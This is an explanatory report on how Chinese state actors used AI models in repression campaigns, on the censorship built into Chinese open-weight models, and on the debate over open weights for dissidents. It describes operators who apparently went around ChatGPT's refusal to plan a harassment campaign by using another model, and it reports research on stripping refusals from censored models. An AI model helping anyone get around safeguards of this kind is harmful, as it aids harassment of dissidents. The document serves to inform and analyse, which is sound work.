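In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a more detailed case, involving a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. These reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called it "transnational repression", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

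The user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators said they had posted a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and had filed thousands of complaints to get X to restrict another critic, Hui Bo. Taiwan News reported that in one case operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law. OpenAI found online evidence matching several of the campaigns. False reports of Jie's death had spread, and X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025.

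This is the best evidence so far that a state agency uses self-hosted models in a campaign of repression, but it doesn't show how much the models contribute. OpenAI did not link any particular tactic to a local model. The fake obituary dates from August 2023, before DeepSeek released its first model. That same year, US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents with fake accounts and hacking their livestreams. Much of this capacity came from a large staff and few legal limits.

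One episode is close to a direct test of whether a hosted model's refusal matters. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead anyway. CyberScoop thought the group had probably prepared it with a different model.

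After ChatGPT declined to refine the plan, the operators may well have used an open model instead, but they didn't necessarily need one. The user's original request already set out a plan in six parts, and the later report followed five of them. People had largely written the plan already and could have finished it by hand.

The campaign also failed to find an audience. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the campaign's most popular meme on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. These takedowns were probably a bigger obstacle than ChatGPT's refusal.

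OpenAI's policy newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, argued that it is a mistake to measure China's influence operations by likes and retweets. This is true of harassment, because a forged obituary or a threat from a fake official can frighten its target even if nobody else sees it. The argument is less convincing for the Takaichi campaign, which was meant to change public opinion.

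Some Chinese operators still preferred a hosted model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more groups that had used ChatGPT, even though they had to disguise their location to reach it from China. One asked it to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it. The other group asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a prominent dissident known as Teacher Li, and ChatGPT refused.

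OpenAI could not say why these groups chose an American service over Chinese open-weight models. The groups may have found it better or been used to it. Free local models had not replaced hosted ones for everyone doing this work, though OpenAI can see only the operators who use ChatGPT.

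## Open-weight models as carriers of censorship and as a way around it

According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a Chinese police operation against dissidents used local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. The dissidents can download the same models. But the companies that make them must follow Chinese censorship law, so how useful the models are to a critic of the government depends partly on how much censorship the downloaded versions contain.

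### Filters on the service and bias in the weights

A company can censor a chatbot with a filter on its servers, separate from the model, that blocks certain questions and answers. It can also censor the model itself by choosing the text it learns from and then training it to refuse or to give approved answers. A user who self-hosts the model avoids the filter but not the effects of training, which are in the weights.

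*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, describes a Chinese national standard from 2025. Under the standard, developers must exclude any training source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Their models must decline at least 95 percent of test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5 percent of those on permitted subjects.

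Ryan and colleagues separated the two kinds of censorship by sending the same 160 images to the same models through different hosts. The images covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They asked for descriptions in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba, responded to fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive images through Alibaba's hosting service. Most of the other requests produced error messages about inappropriate content. On a US company's servers, the same model responded to 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. Most of the blocking therefore came from Alibaba's filter, but the remaining refusals in Chinese probably came from the model's weights. Another Chinese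 model, GLM, hardly ever refused on a US host, though its descriptions of Tiananmen images still avoided words such as "crackdown".

Alibaba's filter was also cruder than the model. It blocked some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, while the US-hosted copy of the model described them all.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found political censorship in the downloadable version of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that American models flagged as harmful. R1 openly refused only 3 percent of these. It gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China, without the step-by-step reasoning it normally shows. Because the collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, it illustrates the censorship but can't be used to measure how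 common it is.

### "Uncensored" copies of DeepSeek

Soon after R1's release, programmers published altered copies that they described as uncensored. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, tested one for the project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025). He compared it with DeepSeek's own app and with a copy hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

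Colville asked in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools during the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. R1 praised the government's rescue work and gave no number, although its visible reasoning mentioned an official figure of about 5,000. The "uncensored" copy followed the same pattern. Asked in Chinese about Taiwanese identity, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". In English, it said that 50 to 60 percent of people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, but cast doubt on the surveys. When asked a similar question about Scottish identity, it simply gave a percentage.

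Colville argued that people who call such models uncensored are looking for the wrong signs of censorship. Chinese propaganda officials delete material, but they also "guide" public opinion by promoting official sources and favourable facts. A model trained on the results can repeat the official version without ever refusing a question.

Professional retraining did only somewhat better. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on about 300 topics that China censors and released the result as R1-1776. In the China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), Colville found that R1-1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English. In Chinese, it still repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and denied abuses in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. Nvidia, the American chip designer, offered R1 to business customers, apparently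 without retraining it, and left any correction to them.

These are only examples, since Colville did not report how many questions he asked or how often each answer came up. The "uncensored" copy he ran was a smaller model because R1 was too big for his computers.

### How often Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study from 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media.

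When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

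Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more questions simply because they learn from Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have removed material. When the same questions were asked in English, every model refused less, but the change was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that companies restrict political answers on purpose. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

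Pan and Xu's figures are a poor guide to how the models would respond to someone hosting them independently. Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, where a host can add its own filter, as the ASPI tests showed. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023.

### Whether outsiders can remove the bias

Supporters of open models reply that anyone can inspect published weights and correct them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes altered versions of R1 that answer political questions and keep most of the model's ability. It concludes that R1's censorship can be removed, but not easily. It adds that outsiders cannot tell whether censorship in a closed model comes from a filter or from the weights. The ASPI comparison supports this point, since American firms could host Qwen and GLM only because the weights were public.

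The most careful test of an "uncensored" model comes from Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at a university, compared two models with copies that other people had edited to stop them refusing. Each model gave yes-or-no judgements on pairs of opposing statements, one matching Taiwan's position and one matching Beijing's. The score for a pair is

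P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement),

where P is the probability that the model answers yes. The average runs from −1, for a model that always sides with Beijing, to +1, for one that always sides with Taiwan.

The edit removed all of Qwen's refusals about the 1989 protests and raised its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited Qwen still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. This makes sense because the edit only suppresses refusals. A four-sentence instruction at the start of the conversation raised the scores much more, to between 0.93 and 0.97. Users can therefore steer the model easily, but the instruction doesn't make it neutral, since a perfect score means full agreement with Taiwan's side.

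Other subjects may be easier to correct than Taiwan's status, because they depend more on facts that the model has already learned. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models hold accurate information about subjects such as Falun Gong, but their training suppresses it. Outsiders could recover much of this information, but no technique eliminated every false answer.

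Choosing an American model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ko asked an open-weight model from Nvidia whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability of a yes was 0.03 in English, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.91 in Simplified characters. The training text is one likely reason. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Simplified passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional ones. Nvidia also used some training data generated with Chinese models, but Ko could not say whether that contributed. Fortune (2026) reported other research suggesting that China's controlled media affect Western models, though it found no proof that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

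Open weights give users some protection against tightening censorship, because a saved copy of an older model doesn't change, while a hosted service can impose new restrictions on all its users at once. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reported research by Colville suggesting that censorship in Chinese models had tightened within a few months.

Published weights can therefore carry a government's version of events abroad, and foreign companies may pass it on without noticing. Pan and Xu point out that people who know little about a subject are the least likely to spot a distorted answer. But the downloaded model is usually less censored and easier to correct than the Chinese company's chatbot that someone might otherwise use.

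### Models in police stations, prisons and censors' offices

Most of the ASPI report covers the Chinese state's use of AI. Ryan and colleagues drew on procurement documents, state media and official social media posts. The Human Rights Foundation, whose case for open models appears below, paid for the report. Colville was one of its outside reviewers.

| User | Model | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
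| Hangzhou's "City Brain", February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Processing city data; police also use the City Brain to find fugitives |
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles |
| Fujian's prison administration, March 2025 | DeepSeek | Profiling prisoners and predicting their behaviour |
| Shanghai prosecutors | Models trained from 2023, with DeepSeek added in March 2025 | Reviewing evidence and recommending sentences |
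| 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, by October 2024 | Spark, from the Chinese company iFlyTek | Not specified |
| Customers of Baidu's censorship platform | Baidu's Ernie | Screening text, images, audio and video |

In Shanghai, prosecutors who want a lighter outcome than the system recommends must explain why in writing and get approval. Defence lawyers cannot examine how a related system assesses the danger a suspect poses.

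Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of these capabilities may be marketing. They do not say whether the agencies downloaded DeepSeek or used a hosted version.

Still, the dates suggest that DeepSeek's published weights may have mattered. Within weeks of R1's release, police in a rural county announced that they were using DeepSeek. Free weights could let an office with a small budget do this, although officials also had a political incentive to be seen using a celebrated Chinese product. Ryan and colleagues argue that published weights make it cheaper for Chinese firms and universities to build censorship and surveillance tools, but give no example of a tool that became cheaper this way.

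The Chinese state already had good alternatives to DeepSeek. iFlyTek's case-handling system for Shanghai dates from 2019, and dozens of judicial bodies had its Spark model before R1 existed. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built their own censorship systems and sell such tools to smaller companies that must police their users. Baidu also offers a version that customers can install on their own servers, which gives them the privacy of self-hosting without a public release of weights. DeepSeek probably saved some agencies money and time, but it seems to have added little capacity.

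People also still do part of the censorship work. ASPI's researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, with pay most often between $420 and $840 a month. Employers wanted people who could recognise satire, coded language and changes in what the party considers sensitive.

Surveillance in minority languages might be an exception. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because few customers would pay for them to do better, so the state is funding the work itself. A government laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor what their speakers post online. Ryan and colleagues do not say how the laboratory builds its models, but if it adapts open-weight ones, these may be giving the state an ability that it could not easily buy.

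### The Human Rights Foundation's case for open models

The Human Rights Foundation, a New York nonprofit that supports dissidents, sees the same technology as a protection. Its chief strategy officer, Alex Gladstein, argued this in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, a 2026 essay for the Journal of Democracy.

Gladstein worries that the provider of a hosted model can spy on activists or cut them off, by its own choice or because a government forces it to. Self-hosting an open-weight model avoids dependence on a provider. He writes that by May 2026 a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. He concludes that human rights groups can be sure of access to AI only if open-weight models become standard, or at least widely available on servers whose operators can't read what users type.

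Such servers use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that hides data from the company running the machine. The foundation and a company called Finite have built an app that lets activists choose between a model protected this way and a more powerful hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Activists can use the private model for sensitive work, much as they already choose between Signal and email.

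Gladstein also argues that activists have more to gain than governments, because rulers already have investigators, publicity firms and banks, while dissident groups typically have none. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, could give a small group some of the same help. For example, a Turkish pro-democracy organisation with 20 employees could draft a donor report in minutes instead of days. He thinks the latest open-weight models are good enough for this.

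The foundation has more evidence of activity than of results. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* described a hackathon in early 2026 that paired eight dissidents with programmers. It also reported growing use of Bitchat, an offline messaging app written with AI help, during internet shutdowns in Uganda and Iran. Bitchat is a good example of what AI coding tools can do for activists, but people don't need a language model to run it. Claude Code, one of the coding tools the newsletter praised, comes from Anthropic, whose models are hosted.

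### Hardware, seizure and the same file for the police

Running a capable model privately takes expensive equipment. Colville could not run the full R1 on his own computers. Ko fitted a heavily compressed model with 74 billion parameters onto one top-end consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, but many activists in poor countries could not afford such a card. Phones can run only much smaller models. A protected server avoids the expense, but it needs a provider willing to serve the user and an internet connection, so it would be useless in a shutdown like Iran's.

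Gladstein concedes that open-source tools are harder to set up and that security can be a serious challenge. He does not discuss what happens if a government punishes people for having an open-weight model. Police who seize an unlocked laptop can find the model and the saved conversations. His proposed "organizational brain", which would collect a group's meeting transcripts and staff updates in one system, could make a single seizure much more damaging.

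He also does not discuss censorship in Chinese models, although he names DeepSeek as a model that can power an agent and his foundation paid for the ASPI report. When Ryan and colleagues showed Qwen a photograph of a rally for Uyghur rights, its English description was fairly balanced, but its Chinese description labelled the event politically biased and repeated government talking points. An activist would notice this slant in a single answer, but might miss it if an agent were summarising thousands of Chinese posts.

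Police can download any model that activists can. Gladstein accepts this, but expects governments to benefit only incrementally because they already have so many resources. The ASPI report suggests a problem with that argument. China has collected enormous amounts of surveillance data, and its officials see combining and analysing it as a major unsolved task. A language model could help with that, while a 20-person activist group has no comparable backlog. Open weights would matter most for this work to a government that has bought cameras and phone-tracking equipment but has no AI industry.

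Like the foundation, Ryan and colleagues favour openness. They want democracies to prefer open-weight or inspectable models when funding research or buying AI. They also want democracies to restrict exports of tools made mainly for censorship or surveillance, and suggest a watchlist of models with built-in censorship that companies would need a licence to export. Depending on its wording, such a rule might stop Nvidia from offering R1 to customers abroad, but it would not stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights in China.
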